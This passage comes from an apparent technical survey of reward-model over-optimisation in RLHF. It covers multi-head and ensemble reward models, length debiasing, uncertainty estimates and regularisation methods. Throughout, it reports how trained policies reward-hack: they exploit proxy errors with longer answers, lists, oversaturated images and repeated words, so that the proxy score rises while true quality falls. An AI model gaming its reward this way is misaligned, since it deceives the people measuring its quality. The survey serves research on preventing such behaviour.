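Other errors are easier to correct because the feature vector already contains the relevant information. Huang and colleagues compared eight over-optimised responses with eight normal ones for each of several prompts, and found that hidden states were much less similar between the two groups than within them. A different head might therefore have distinguished the groups, even though the existing one scored the over-optimised responses highly.

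Fein and colleagues tested whether they could remove biases at this level without retraining. To find a length direction, they subtracted the average feature vector of concise correct answers from that of wordy correct answers. They removed the component along that direction from every feature vector before it reached the head. This reduced length bias, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. In best-of-64 sampling on mathematics problems, it cut the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.076 to 0.007, but accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

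The method also reduced the bias against uncertainty and, in some models, a preference for answers in particular positions. It failed on agreement with the user, because removing that direction made the reward models less likely to endorse a user's correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. Likewise, when a misleading feature and a useful one lie along the same direction, a linear head cannot lower the weight on one without lowering the weight on the other.

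The length of the feature vector can be a problem as well as its direction. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, write the score of a linear head, ignoring the constant, as

score = ‖w‖ × ‖h‖ × cos ψ

where ‖w‖ and ‖h‖ are the lengths, or norms, of the weight vector and the feature vector, and ψ is the angle between them. If two responses have feature vectors in the same direction with norms of 10 and 20, the second gets twice the score. The researchers found that ‖w‖ stayed close to its initial value of 1 during training. The Bradley-Terry loss instead widened score differences by changing the feature vectors, and the distance between preferred and rejected responses became larger and more variable. They propose that this excessive spread in norms is a major reason why reward models fail on new data.

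To test the idea, they trained reward models on 51,200 pairs of responses written by 17 language models, using an existing reward model as the gold model. They measured agreement with the gold ranking by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For one standard reward model, tau was 0.705 on new prompts answered by language models whose responses it had trained on, and 0.587 when the answers came from four other language models.

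They then penalised the square of the average score in each training batch. Norms became less spread out and more consistent between familiar and unfamiliar data, and agreement with the gold model improved in every test. When they trained policies against each kind of reward model, the gold score kept rising with the penalised model but stagnated in the second half of training with the standard one.

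This is good evidence that the penalty helps, but weaker evidence that norms are the cause. Large positive and negative scores cancel in an average, so the penalty does not limit extreme scores directly. Normalising the scores explicitly did worse in every test, which suggests that norms also carry useful information. The study also uses "over-optimisation" differently, to mean that a reward model improves on familiar data while stagnating or getting worse on unfamiliar data. The gold score of the policy trained against the standard reward model levelled off rather than falling.

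In a separate test on RM-Bench, the strongest penalty raised accuracy from 47.8% to 55.7% on the pairs with the subtlest differences, but lowered it from 88.4% to 81.9% on easy pairs. Overall accuracy stayed at about 70%.

### What over-optimised images look like

Some of these failures are easy to see in images. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator against several reward models, including HPS, GDino and ORM. HPS predicts human preferences between images. GDino uses an object detector to check whether the image contains what the prompt asked for. ORM uses a multimodal language model to judge whether the image matches the prompt.

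Each reward distorted the images differently. Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, and the other quality measures began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Training on GDino or ORM produced simpler scenes centred on the requested objects, while measures of aesthetic quality fell. Under every reward, the generator also made structural errors such as duplicated limbs, misshapen tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head.

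Combining HPS with GDino gave steadier improvements on the other measures, but the images remained oversaturated and the structural errors persisted. To find out why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images in which only one image had a structural error. HPS scored the image without the error higher in 108 pairs, close to chance. GDino gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, and ORM did so in 149. Neither HPS nor GDino reliably scored the image without the error higher, so adding their scores together could not reliably do so either.

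The team then built a reward specifically for structural errors. They used about 200 example images to refine the instructions to a vision-language model, which estimated the probability that an image was free of such errors. It scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs. Adding this reward to HPS and GDino raised the generator's realism score on a separate benchmark from 0.48 to 0.58, but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.60 to 0.52. These were separate reward models rather than heads on one backbone, but the comparison shows that the effect of adding a reward depends heavily on what it measures.

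### What extra heads could change

Averaging several heads can reduce random error if their errors are at least partly independent. In the earlier example, a proxy reward of 3 was 2.45 standard deviations above average and corresponded to a quality gain of 2. Averaging four heads with fully independent errors would cut the error variance from 0.5 to 0.125. Selecting responses 2.45 standard deviations above average on the new score would then raise quality by 2.31. A perfect reward model would raise it by 2.45, so the possible benefit is modest. Averaging would not help if all four heads made the same errors, and heads that share a backbone and training labels probably have many errors in common.

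Extra heads can also change which features the backbone learns. In the example of the two proofs, the preference labels might contain too few similar pairs for the backbone to learn to detect a sign error. Correctness ratings could supply the missing signal, and once the backbone separated the two proofs, the preference head could use the difference too. If the backbone is frozen, new heads can only reweight existing features, though that may be enough when the problem is something like length.

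Disagreement between heads could indicate that a response lies outside the training data. Suppose two heads score responses on two features: length, which varied widely in the training pairs, and another feature that barely varied. Both heads learn a weight of 1 for length, but the labels barely constrain the other weight, which might stay near its random starting value, at 0.3 in the first head and −0.4 in the second. A response with a length of 1 and a value of 5 on the other feature then scores 2.5 from the first head and −1 from the second. Using the minimum score as the reward would stop a policy from exploiting the first head's error.

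Both heads would give a very long response with features (5, 0) a score of 5. They agree because both learned the same spurious rule from the same labels, so taking the minimum or average of their scores offers no protection. The heads also wouldn't disagree about the two proofs with identical feature vectors, since each head would give the flawed proof the same score as the correct one.

Heads trained on different kinds of judgement can avoid some shared errors, but only if at least one set of labels captures what the others miss. A correctness head helps with sign errors if the people or models rating correctness notice them. If they mark down answers that admit uncertainty, as the preference raters do, the correctness head will learn the same bias and both heads will favour confident wrong answers.

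## Several heads trained on the same preferences

The multi-head design that needs the least compute attaches several linear heads to a single backbone, trains them all on the same preference pairs, and uses the lowest score as the reward. The policy then receives a high reward only for responses that every head scores highly. This design is based on an older one that needs more compute, the ensemble of complete reward models, and most of the evidence about combining scores comes from those ensembles.

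### Ensembles of separate reward models

Two studies that first appeared in late 2023 are the basis for later designs, which still borrow their methods. The studies are otherwise mainly of historical interest because their models were tiny by current standards.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment of Gao and colleagues with openly available models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion, and the gold model had 7 billion. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators, who typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same 46,000 prompts. The members differed only in their random seed, which determined the head's starting weights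 and the order of the training data.

The researchers compared three ways of combining the scores:

- the mean
- the minimum
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the strength of the penalty for disagreement

Suppose five members score a response 2.0, 1.8, 2.2, 1.9 and −0.4. The mean is 1.5, the minimum is −0.4, and the penalised mean with λ = 0.5 is 1.04.

In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxy reward models raised the final gold score over single reward models by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Simply averaging the ensemble's scores still let the gold score decline when the labels were noisy, but it never declined when using the minimum or the penalised mean.

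Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. The minimum and the penalised mean reduced it without a KL penalty, and eliminated it when a KL penalty of 0.01 was added. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to do the same, and the resulting policy had a clearly lower gold score.

Disagreement between members helps explain these results. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold as PPO optimised the mean, but only by about 20% when the reward included a penalty on variance. The policy trained on the mean was therefore moving towards responses that some members overrated and others did not. Coste and colleagues also found that the proxy with the highest validation loss was not over-optimised, while others with lower losses were. This counts against Gao and colleagues' suggestion that proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust.

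### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They suspected that reward models built from the same pretrained language model would make similar mistakes. To test this, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

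The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. At the largest size, 3B, they ordered 71.4% of Reddit summary pairs correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more once optimisation began. When a 3B reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave rose by 2.21. The average rose by only 1.96 when other reward models from the same pretraining run scored the chosen summaries, and by 1.68 when models from different runs did. Comparing ensemble members that share a pretraining run would therefore show less than half as much of the overestimate as comparing members pretrained independently.

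Averaging reward models helped more when they had different pretraining seeds than when they had different fine-tuning seeds. In best-of-64 sampling, summaries chosen by a single 3B reward model beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. The mean of five reward models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and the mean of five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90.0%. The judge was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of these models' errors. When the researchers used a separate language model as the judge, they saw more reward hacking in the PPO runs.

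Even the ensembles with different pretraining seeds shared some failures. About 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data were lists, compared with roughly 50% of the policy's responses after PPO against the ensemble. When the policy was trained for summary quality, its summaries doubled in length. When it was trained for factual accuracy, its summaries became short and left out most of the numbers, because making fewer claims reduces the chance of error. In each case, all the members rewarded the change. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the training data but underestimate it far away, where the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

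Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, have since proved a version of this for the mean. They treat each reward model as an independent draw from a training procedure. As n grows, the policy optimised against the mean of n draws approaches the one optimised against the procedure's average reward model, and the gap in true reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the average reward model is biased, adding members to the ensemble does not remove the bias. The paper names fine-tuning from one base model as a likely source of such shared errors.

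### The minimum rule

For two heads, the minimum is exactly the mean minus half the disagreement:

min(a, b) = (a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2

The minimum of two heads' scores equals their mean minus half the difference between them. For example, scores of 2.5 and −1 have a mean of 0.75 and differ by 3.5, so the minimum is 0.75 − 1.75 = −1. Taking the minimum improves on the mean only if the heads' scores differ more for overrated responses than for good ones. If they differ equally for all responses, taking the minimum lowers every score by a similar amount and leaves the ranking mostly unchanged.

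Taking the minimum score across heads also requires the heads to share a zero point. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't set one, and each head's zero point can vary from prompt to prompt. Suppose head A scores two responses 1 and 0, while head B scores them 10 and 11. The minimum is A's score for both responses, so B's preference for the second has no effect.

Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores each head gives to a pair of responses. The penalty centres each head's scores on zero, so A's scores become 0.5 and −0.5 and B's become −0.5 and 0.5. The minimum is then −0.5 for both responses, as it should be when the heads rank them in opposite orders.

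Evidence that taking the minimum of the predictors' scores works better than taking their mean is mixed. Coste and colleagues found the minimum safer when labels were noisy, but Eisenstein and colleagues found it inferior overall. In their best-of-64 test with different pretraining seeds, the minimum won 88.3% of comparisons at the 3B model size, against 90.0% for the mean. It was slightly ahead only at the smallest size (72.7% against 72.1%). The minimum therefore seems most useful when individual predictors are unreliable. Otherwise, it discards information from all but one of them.

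### Three heads in place of three models

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, asked whether heads on a shared backbone could replace the full ensemble. They used the OPT family of language models, with 1.3B parameters for both the policy and the proxy and 6.7B for the gold model. The data came from AlpacaFarm, the same collection of instructions that Coste and colleagues used, again with 25% label noise. They ran PPO for 15 epochs against three kinds of reward:

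1. a single reward model
2. the minimum of three separate reward models
3. the minimum of three linear heads on one backbone

During optimisation against the single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell. The three heads prevented most of this decline, and their gold scores were similar to those of the full ensemble. These results are averages over three seeds.

The paper doesn't report how much memory and compute the shared backbone saves, but we can estimate this roughly from the architecture. Three 1.3B reward models have 3.9 billion parameters, which take up 7.8 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A single backbone takes up 2.6 gigabytes, and three heads add only about 6,000 parameters, since OPT-1.3B has feature vectors of 2,048 numbers. Scoring a response during PPO takes one pass through a backbone instead of three. Sharing the backbone reduced training compute even more,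 because the researchers trained the multi-head model for one epoch and each ensemble member for three, which means one pass through the data with a 1.3B model instead of nine.

The difference in training time complicates the comparison. When Ahmed and colleagues trained the ensemble members for only one epoch, the ensemble failed to prevent over-optimisation. They suggest that the multi-head design copes better with features that the data leave undetermined. Alternatively, the one-epoch schedule itself may have protected the multi-head model, because a quarter of the labels were wrong and further passes give a network more opportunity to memorise mistakes. A single-head model trained for one epoch would help separate the two explanations, but the paper reports no such run.

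Two further choices limit what the experiment can establish. Ahmed and colleagues compared against an ensemble of only three members, which may be a weak standard to match. They said earlier work had found no benefit from four or five, but Coste and colleagues reported a noticeable gap between three members and four. The paper also doesn't mention aligning the heads' zero points before taking the minimum. Without that step, if one head scored consistently lower than the others, the reward would have come mostly from that head.

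### Does disagreement reveal error?

Earlier results from Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, give reason for caution. They trained ensembles on Reddit summaries and measured how well disagreement between members predicted mistakes. To know the right answers exactly, they trained one reward model on all the human labels, treated its probabilities as the truth, and then trained ensembles on labels sampled from those probabilities. For each pair of summaries, they compared the variance of the members' predictions with the distance between the ensemble's prediction and the truth.

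The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. Even with 42, disagreement accounted for only about 13% of the variation in error. Using disagreement to choose which pairs to label also worked no better than choosing them at random. The ensemble's overall probabilities were well calibrated, even though disagreement was a weak guide to its mistakes. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model.

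Each member in the 2022 study was a complete copy of the pretrained model with a new final layer, and training adjusted every layer of every copy. Ahmed and colleagues incorrectly describe the result as one about linear heads on a shared backbone. Heads that share a backbone can differ less, so their disagreement could well be an even poorer guide to error.

In reply, Ahmed and colleagues attribute the weak correlation to the task. They argue that AlpacaFarm has more open-ended questions than a summarisation dataset, so more of the error may come from gaps in what the reward model has learned, which disagreement between heads can detect. This is plausible but weakly supported, because elsewhere they describe AlpacaFarm as mostly closed questions with well-defined answers. They also tested calibration rather than the correlation between disagreement and error. They found that responses the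 minimum rule favoured with high confidence were better than predicted. This is consistent with a cautious reward, but it does not show that the heads disagree where they are wrong.

### Why heads on one backbone converge

With a frozen backbone, one can prove that identical training leads to identical heads. Each preference pair reduces to a single vector Δh, the feature vector of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. A linear head with weights w then minimises

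L(w) = average of log(1 + exp(−w · Δh)) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where the last term is the usual penalty on large weights. The first term is convex in w, and the penalty makes the whole loss strictly convex, so there is exactly one minimum. Heads trained on the same pairs until they converge all end up there, whatever their starting weights and whatever order the data came in. A hundred of them would be a hundred copies of the same head.

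In practice, heads can keep some differences if the penalty is weak or the training short. Under gradient descent, each step shrinks the gap between two heads' weights on a feature by a fraction of roughly

learning rate × p(1 − p) × (typical difference in the feature)²

where p is the predicted probability of the preferred response. This assumes that the features vary independently and that the penalty is negligible. Take two heads whose weights start 0.7 apart, a learning rate of 0.1, and p near 0.5, so that p(1 − p) is 0.25. If the feature typically differs by 1 between the two responses in a pair, 200 steps reduce the gap from 0.7 to 0.004. If it typically differs by only 0.02, the gap is still 0.699.

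The remaining disagreement between heads is therefore mostly about features that barely varied in the training data. The two heads in the earlier example agreed about length because length did vary in that data.

This pull remains when the backbone is trained too. At each step, all the heads receive the same features, and each head's loss is convex in that head's weights. The distance between two heads' weights therefore never grows if the heads are trained with small gradient steps on the same batches. Their scores can still move apart if the backbone enlarges a feature on which the weights differ, but the heads cannot learn to rely on different features the way separate reward models can.

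Heads stay different only if each is trained on a different loss. Gleave and Irving randomly weighted each comparison 0 or 2 for each ensemble member, so that each learned from a different half of the data. The correlation between disagreement and error was usually slightly higher with this method, but the difference was not statistically significant. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward-model uncertainty, instead penalises each head for moving away from its own random starting weights, which gives each head's loss a different minimum. The heads still agree where the data are informative, but stay near their starting points elsewhere.

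### How much correlated errors cost

Shared errors reduce the benefit of averaging very quickly. If k predictors each have error variance v, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

v × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k

In the earlier example of selection on noise, quality has variance 1 and the reward model's error has variance 0.5, so a proxy gain of 3 corresponds to a quality gain of 2. Averaging two predictors with independent errors halves the error variance to 0.25, and the same proxy gain corresponds to a quality gain of 3/1.25 = 2.4. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the error variance falls only to 0.475, and the quality gain is 3/1.475, or about 2.03.

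Adding heads barely helps when their errors have a correlation of 0.9. The error variance can never fall below 0.45, so even an unlimited number of heads would give a quality gain of only 2.07. Two predictors with independent errors do much better. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore prioritise making the heads different over adding more of them.

The same correlation weakens the minimum rule. In this example, the minimum of two predictors with independent errors is on average 0.40 below their mean. When the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the minimum is only 0.13 below, so a response that exploits a shared error incurs almost no penalty.

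### Estimating uncertainty from a single head

If surviving disagreement mostly reflects how little a feature varied in training, one can calculate that directly and use a single head. The calculation treats the head's weights as uncertain and asks how tightly the training pairs constrain them. For a response with feature vector h, the uncertainty of its score is

u = √(hᵀ H⁻¹ h), where H = λI + the sum of Δh Δhᵀ over the training pairs

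The matrix H measures how much the pairs varied in each direction, and I is the identity matrix. The full version of H also weights each pair by p(1 − p), but *RewardUQ* omits this factor to save computation. Subtracting a multiple of u from the score gives a cautious reward that serves the same purpose as the minimum.

Suppose λ = 1 and there are 10,000 training pairs. The responses in each pair differ by about 1 in length and by about 0.02 in an unrelated feature. H then has entries of 10,001 for length and 5 for the other feature. A response with a length of 1 and a value of 5 on the other feature has an uncertainty of √(1/10,001 + 25/5), or about 2.24. A very long response, with a length of 5 and a value of 0 on the other feature, has an uncertainty of only 0.05. The formula flags the unfamiliar feature, as several heads might, but like them it fails to detect a spurious rule about length.

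In 2024, Zhang, Ton and colleagues proposed a last-layer method of this kind that trains the policy to do well in the worst case the uncertainty allows. Eisenstein and colleagues object that such methods capture only the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of preference pairs. These methods treat the backbone's features as fixed, so they cannot account for the different features that another pretraining run would have produced. Several heads on one frozen backbone have the same limitation.

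*RewardUQ* compared this formula with an ensemble of small nonlinear heads on a frozen backbone, an ensemble of LoRA adapters, and random dropout in a fine-tuned language model. LoRA adapters are small sets of trainable weights added throughout a network, so each member of that ensemble can change the features as well as the head. The study scored each method on whether its confidence was high when its predictions were right and low when they were wrong. The formula did best in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset.

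The choice of backbone had a larger effect. Both frozen-backbone methods did much better with a backbone from an existing reward model than with one from a general language model. On general backbones, they did worse than the two methods that adjusted the network itself. *RewardUQ* did not optimise a policy against any of these rewards, so its results don't show which method best limits over-optimisation. An earlier comparison by Zhang, Chen and colleagues provides some evidence, having found that ensembles of LoRA adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads.

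### Several experts inside the backbone

A more recent paper, *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2025), puts the diversity deeper in the network, in the feed-forward layers. It starts from an ordinary reward model and expands each of these layers into eight parallel versions called experts. One shared expert processes every token, and a small routing network chooses two, four or six of the others for each token. After training, Fu and Xue merge the experts in each layer by averaging their parameters, with a fixed weight for the shared expert and weights for the rest that reflect how heavily the router used them. The merged model is the same size as the original and takes no more compute to run.

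Tests of the method on AlpacaFarm used four small language models, an 8B gold model and no KL penalty. With TinyLlama-1.1B as the base, the gold score with the ordinary reward model rose early and then collapsed. With the merged model, it rose for most of the run and declined slightly near the end. The merged model also led to higher gold scores than ensembles of four reward models combined by the mean, the minimum or the penalised mean. Models with four or six routed experts had lower gold scores when left unmerged, so merging contributed to this result.

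The advantage was smaller when a language model compared the final responses. With six routed experts, the policy won 36.4% of comparisons against the policy trained on the ordinary reward model, lost 23.3% and tied the rest. With two experts, it won 28.9% and lost 28.1%.

The ordinary reward model was a very weak baseline. On three sets of human preference pairs, the TinyLlama version was 51.2%, 44.6% and 52.2% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The best merged model reached 58.4%, 57.6% and 60.8%. Some of the improvement under PPO may therefore come from replacing a reward model that was little better than chance, and it is unclear how much would remain with a competent baseline. Still, unlike linear heads on one backbone, the experts can learn different features before the merge.

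### When to try it

Several heads trained on the same preferences are worth trying when a developer is already training a reward model, the labels are noisy, and there is no budget for a second model. Ahmed and colleagues' results suggest that the extra heads can help. Extra heads are a poor way to correct a known bias throughout the labels, such as a preference for length, because every head will learn it.

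A developer who tries the design should centre each head's scores before taking a minimum and give each head its own data weights or its own anchor to its starting point. The developer should also check how closely the heads' scores agree on responses from a partly optimised policy, since agreement on ordinary validation pairs is not very informative. If the scores are almost identical on those responses, taking the minimum makes almost no difference, and the last-layer formula offers a similar kind of caution without extra heads.

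If there is enough memory for two complete reward models, the results of Eisenstein and colleagues support building them on separately pretrained language models. Two language models from different developers would probably differ more than two that vary only in their pretraining seed, although Eisenstein and colleagues did not test this.

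## Helper heads that are discarded after training

Helper heads can improve a reward model without contributing to its score, either by changing the features that the backbone learns or by absorbing a bias that would otherwise affect the score. Once the developer has discarded them, scoring a response takes about as much compute as with an ordinary reward model.

### A head that absorbs length

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a reward model two linear heads, one for quality and one for length. The sum of their scores is trained to predict which response people preferred, but only the quality score serves as the reward during policy optimisation.

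Training minimises the sum of three losses:

- **Preference loss:** the Bradley-Terry loss, applied to the summed scores
- **Length loss:** |corr(quality score, length)| − corr(length score, length)
- **Orthogonality loss:** |w_Q · w_L|, where w_Q and w_L are the weights of the two heads

Length is the number of tokens in the response, and corr is the Pearson correlation across a training batch. The length loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. The orthogonality loss pushes the heads to use different directions in the feature vector. A quality head with zero weights would satisfy both of its extra constraints while predicting nothing, so the researchers normalise the weights to prevent this.

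Suppose a long answer scores 0.3 for quality and 0.9 for length, while a short one scores 0.5 and 0.1. The totals are 1.2 and 0.6, so the model predicts a 65% chance that the long answer is preferred. During policy optimisation, the short answer earns the higher reward because the length head has been discarded and only the quality score counts. The length head accounted for the labellers' preference for long answers during training, so the quality head didn't have to learn it.

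Chen and colleagues trained this model, which has a 7B backbone, on 22,065 pairs from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. Kendall's tau between score and length was 0.422 for an ordinary reward model and 0.008 for the quality head. The quality head was only slightly less accurate on test pairs, at 69.2% compared with 70.1%.

The remaining errors show that much of the length preference survived:

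| | Ordinary reward model | Quality head |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when people preferred the longer response | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when people preferred the shorter response | 39.3% | 45.4% |

People preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. Combining these figures shows that the ordinary model scored the longer response higher in about 78% of pairs, and the quality head still did so in about 73%.

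The length loss probably misses this because of how it groups responses. It computes one correlation across the preferred responses in a batch and another across the rejected ones, so it mostly compares answers to different prompts. If the longer answer to every prompt scored 1 and the shorter one 0, scores would be almost unrelated to length in a batch where some prompts need 50 words and others 500. But a policy chooses between answers to the same prompt, so correlating the difference in score with the difference in length within each pair would target that choice more directly.

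### Policies trained without the length head

The policy experiments were still encouraging. Chen and colleagues trained policies with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm that needs no value function. They used GPT-4 to compare each policy's answers with those of the starting policy. Because GPT-4 may itself be biased towards long answers, they plotted the results against average answer length and looked at the best result for each reward model at each length.

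Policies trained on the quality head did better than those trained on the ordinary reward model at every average length above 210 tokens, even though the search over training settings was larger for the ordinary model and included capped rewards and an explicit length penalty. The starting policy averaged 220 tokens. The penalty helped less than the second head. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because subtracting a fixed amount per token can remove only a linear relationship between reward and length.

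Eight students also compared answers to 60 prompts, written by policies whose answers had similar average lengths. They preferred the policies trained on the quality head, by a margin that grew with length. This is good evidence that the method produces better answers at a given length, but weaker evidence about over-optimisation, because the study did not track true quality against proxy reward or KL as optimisation continued.

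### Why the bias has to be named in advance

The length head works because length is easy to measure by counting tokens. Training uses this target to identify which part of the preference signal to remove, and the quality head learns everything else. If labellers also like bulleted lists, and answers with lists are not longer than other answers, nothing in the losses keeps the preference for lists out of the quality score.

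A developer could add a head for lists, but would first have to suspect the problem. In general, every head except the quality head needs its own target. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier proof that unsupervised learning cannot separate the underlying factors without assumptions about the model and data. Some targets are much harder to obtain than a token count. For example, measuring whether an answer agrees with a user's mistake requires knowing that the user was mistaken.

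Even with a good target, removing a correlation can remove useful information. Longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more, and the quality head became less accurate on pairs where people preferred the longer response. The newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested had overcorrected for length.

### A head that keeps predicting text

A helper head can also protect the backbone without targeting any particular bias. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) kept the language model's next-token layer instead of replacing it. Their Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) trains this layer and a new reward head on the same hidden states.

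Helper heads are used because a new head starts with random weights. The gradient it sends to the backbone points along those weights, so the first updates push the features in arbitrary directions. This can damage distinctions that the backbone learned in pretraining. With only 8,000 preference pairs, a reward model with a frozen backbone scored 68.8% on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, while one with a trainable backbone scored 65.1%. With 400,000 pairs, the frozen backbone scored 66.4% and the trainable one scored 73.4%, because the trainable backbone then had enough data to learn useful new features.

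GRM tries to get the benefits of both by minimising

(1 − α) × preference loss + α × text loss

where α sets the weight of the text loss. In the version that worked best overall, the text loss for a preferred response y to prompt x is

−log σ(β log π(y | x)), with β = 0.1

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the text head assigns to the whole response, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For responses longer than a few words, the text loss is close to β times the usual loss for training a language model on the response. It needs no new labels, since it uses responses already in the preference data.

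The benefit was largest on out-of-distribution data. The table shows accuracy for reward models built on a 2B backbone. The models were trained on Unified-Feedback, and the other two test sets are out-of-distribution.

| Training pairs | Test set | Ordinary | Ensemble of three | GRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | Unified-Feedback | 68.8% | 69.9% | 71.5% |
| 40,000 | HHH-Alignment | 70.3% | 72.2% | 78.7% |
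| 40,000 | MT-Bench | 69.1% | 71.1% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | Unified-Feedback | 72.1% | 72.8% | 73.2% |
| 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 73.4% | 76.8% | 79.8% |
| 400,000 | MT-Bench | 71.2% | 73.7% | 73.4% |

On HHH-Alignment, GRM trained on 40,000 pairs beat the ordinary reward model trained on ten times as many. When the text loss used general web text, papers and books instead, GRM did about as well with 400,000 pairs, but with 40,000 it reached only 74.5% on the same test.

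### GRM under optimisation

Yang and colleagues also ran the gold-model experiment, using 20,000 pairs labelled by a 7B gold model and best-of-n sampling with n up to 405, which is a KL divergence of 5 nats. With 7B proxies, the gold score reached about 1.5 for GRM and 0.5 for the ordinary reward model, and some of the other methods levelled off or declined after 4 nats.

The difference was clearer with PPO, which the researchers ran without a KL penalty. Gold scores for the other reward models began to fall early in training while their proxy scores kept rising. For GRM, both scores rose. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels, GRM's gold score still peaked above 1.0 and did not fall much afterwards. In the published sample answers, a policy trained against the minimum of three separate reward models ended up repeating words.

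The gold model's scores may overstate how well GRM does in the 7B experiments. The gold model and the 7B proxies both started as Mistral models, and the text loss keeps a proxy close to its original features, so GRM's scores might match the gold model's partly because the two have similar features. This can't explain the 2B results, which used a Gemma backbone. GPT-4o also compared the trained policies on 100 prompts and chose the GRM policy over the ordinary one in 68% of cases with the 2B reward model and 73% with the 7B one.

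### The dispute over the loss weight

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, which proposed SMORM, argues that predicting text conflicts with predicting preferences and makes GRM unstable. It reports training GRM on 40,000 pairs with weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 on text prediction. GRM's RewardBench scores ranged from about 45 to 65 and were always below those of an ordinary reward model.

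Yang and colleagues had already reported that a weight of 0.1 gave poor out-of-distribution results, and three of those four weights are at least that high. Their default was 0.01, and they preferred 0.001 with a linear reward head. Poor scores at 1 and 10 therefore add little to the case against using GRM as its designers recommend.

The result at 0.01 is harder to dismiss, because it contradicts the original paper, in which GRM scored 66.8 with its default nonlinear reward head and 69.5 with a linear one, compared with 64.5 for the ordinary model. The SMORM paper repeats those GRM scores in its main comparison, where they beat the baseline, even though GRM scored below the baseline in its own runs. Those runs used half the original learning rate, which might explain some of the difference, but neither paper tests this.

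Both papers nevertheless support the claim that the weight matters. When Yang and colleagues replaced their text loss with the standard language-modelling loss, accuracy on HHH-Alignment was 80.7% with a weight of 0.001 and 72.4% with a weight of 0.005.

The formula for the text loss suggests one reason. If the text head assigns a 100-token response a log-probability of −100, the text loss is about 10, while the preference loss for an undecided pair is 0.69. With α = 0.01, the text term contributes 0.1 to the total and the preference term 0.69. With α = 0.1, they contribute 1.0 and 0.62. A 500-token response would raise the text term fivefold, so a weight that suits short answers may be too high for long ones. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens would make the weight easier to transfer between datasets, though it would then need retuning. Until the disagreement is resolved,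 a developer should try several weights below 0.1 and compare them on out-of-distribution pairs.

### Gradient reversal

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes CausalRM, a model designed to separate quality from irrelevant features without naming those features. CausalRM compresses the feature vector into two shorter lists of numbers. The reward head takes only the first list as input, which has 128 numbers and is meant to contain whatever determines quality. The second list has 512 numbers and is meant to hold everything else, such as length and style.

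Two helper heads encourage this split. A reconstruction head learns to rebuild the original feature vector from both lists, so information left out of one has to go into the other. An adversarial head learns to predict human preferences from the second list alone. If it succeeds, that list still contains information about reward, which training should remove.

Gradient reversal removes the information that predicts preferences from the second list. Normally, the gradient of a head's error passes back through the network, and every layer changes to reduce that error. A gradient reversal layer sits between the adversarial head and the second list. It passes the numbers forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back. The head therefore still learns to predict preferences, but the layers beneath it learn to make those predictions worse.

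Suppose one number in the second list is 1 higher for the preferred response, and the adversarial head gives it a weight of 0.5. The head then assigns the correct choice a probability of 0.62. An ordinary gradient step would increase the weight by 0.38 times the learning rate and push the difference between the two responses up with a strength of 0.19. The reversal layer keeps the change to the weight but pushes the difference down with the same strength. If this continues, the difference shrinks towards zero and the head can no longer use it to identify the preferred response.

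The full loss for the backbone and the compression layers is

preference loss + 0.001 × (C₁ + C₂) + 0.001 × reconstruction loss − 0.05 × adversarial loss

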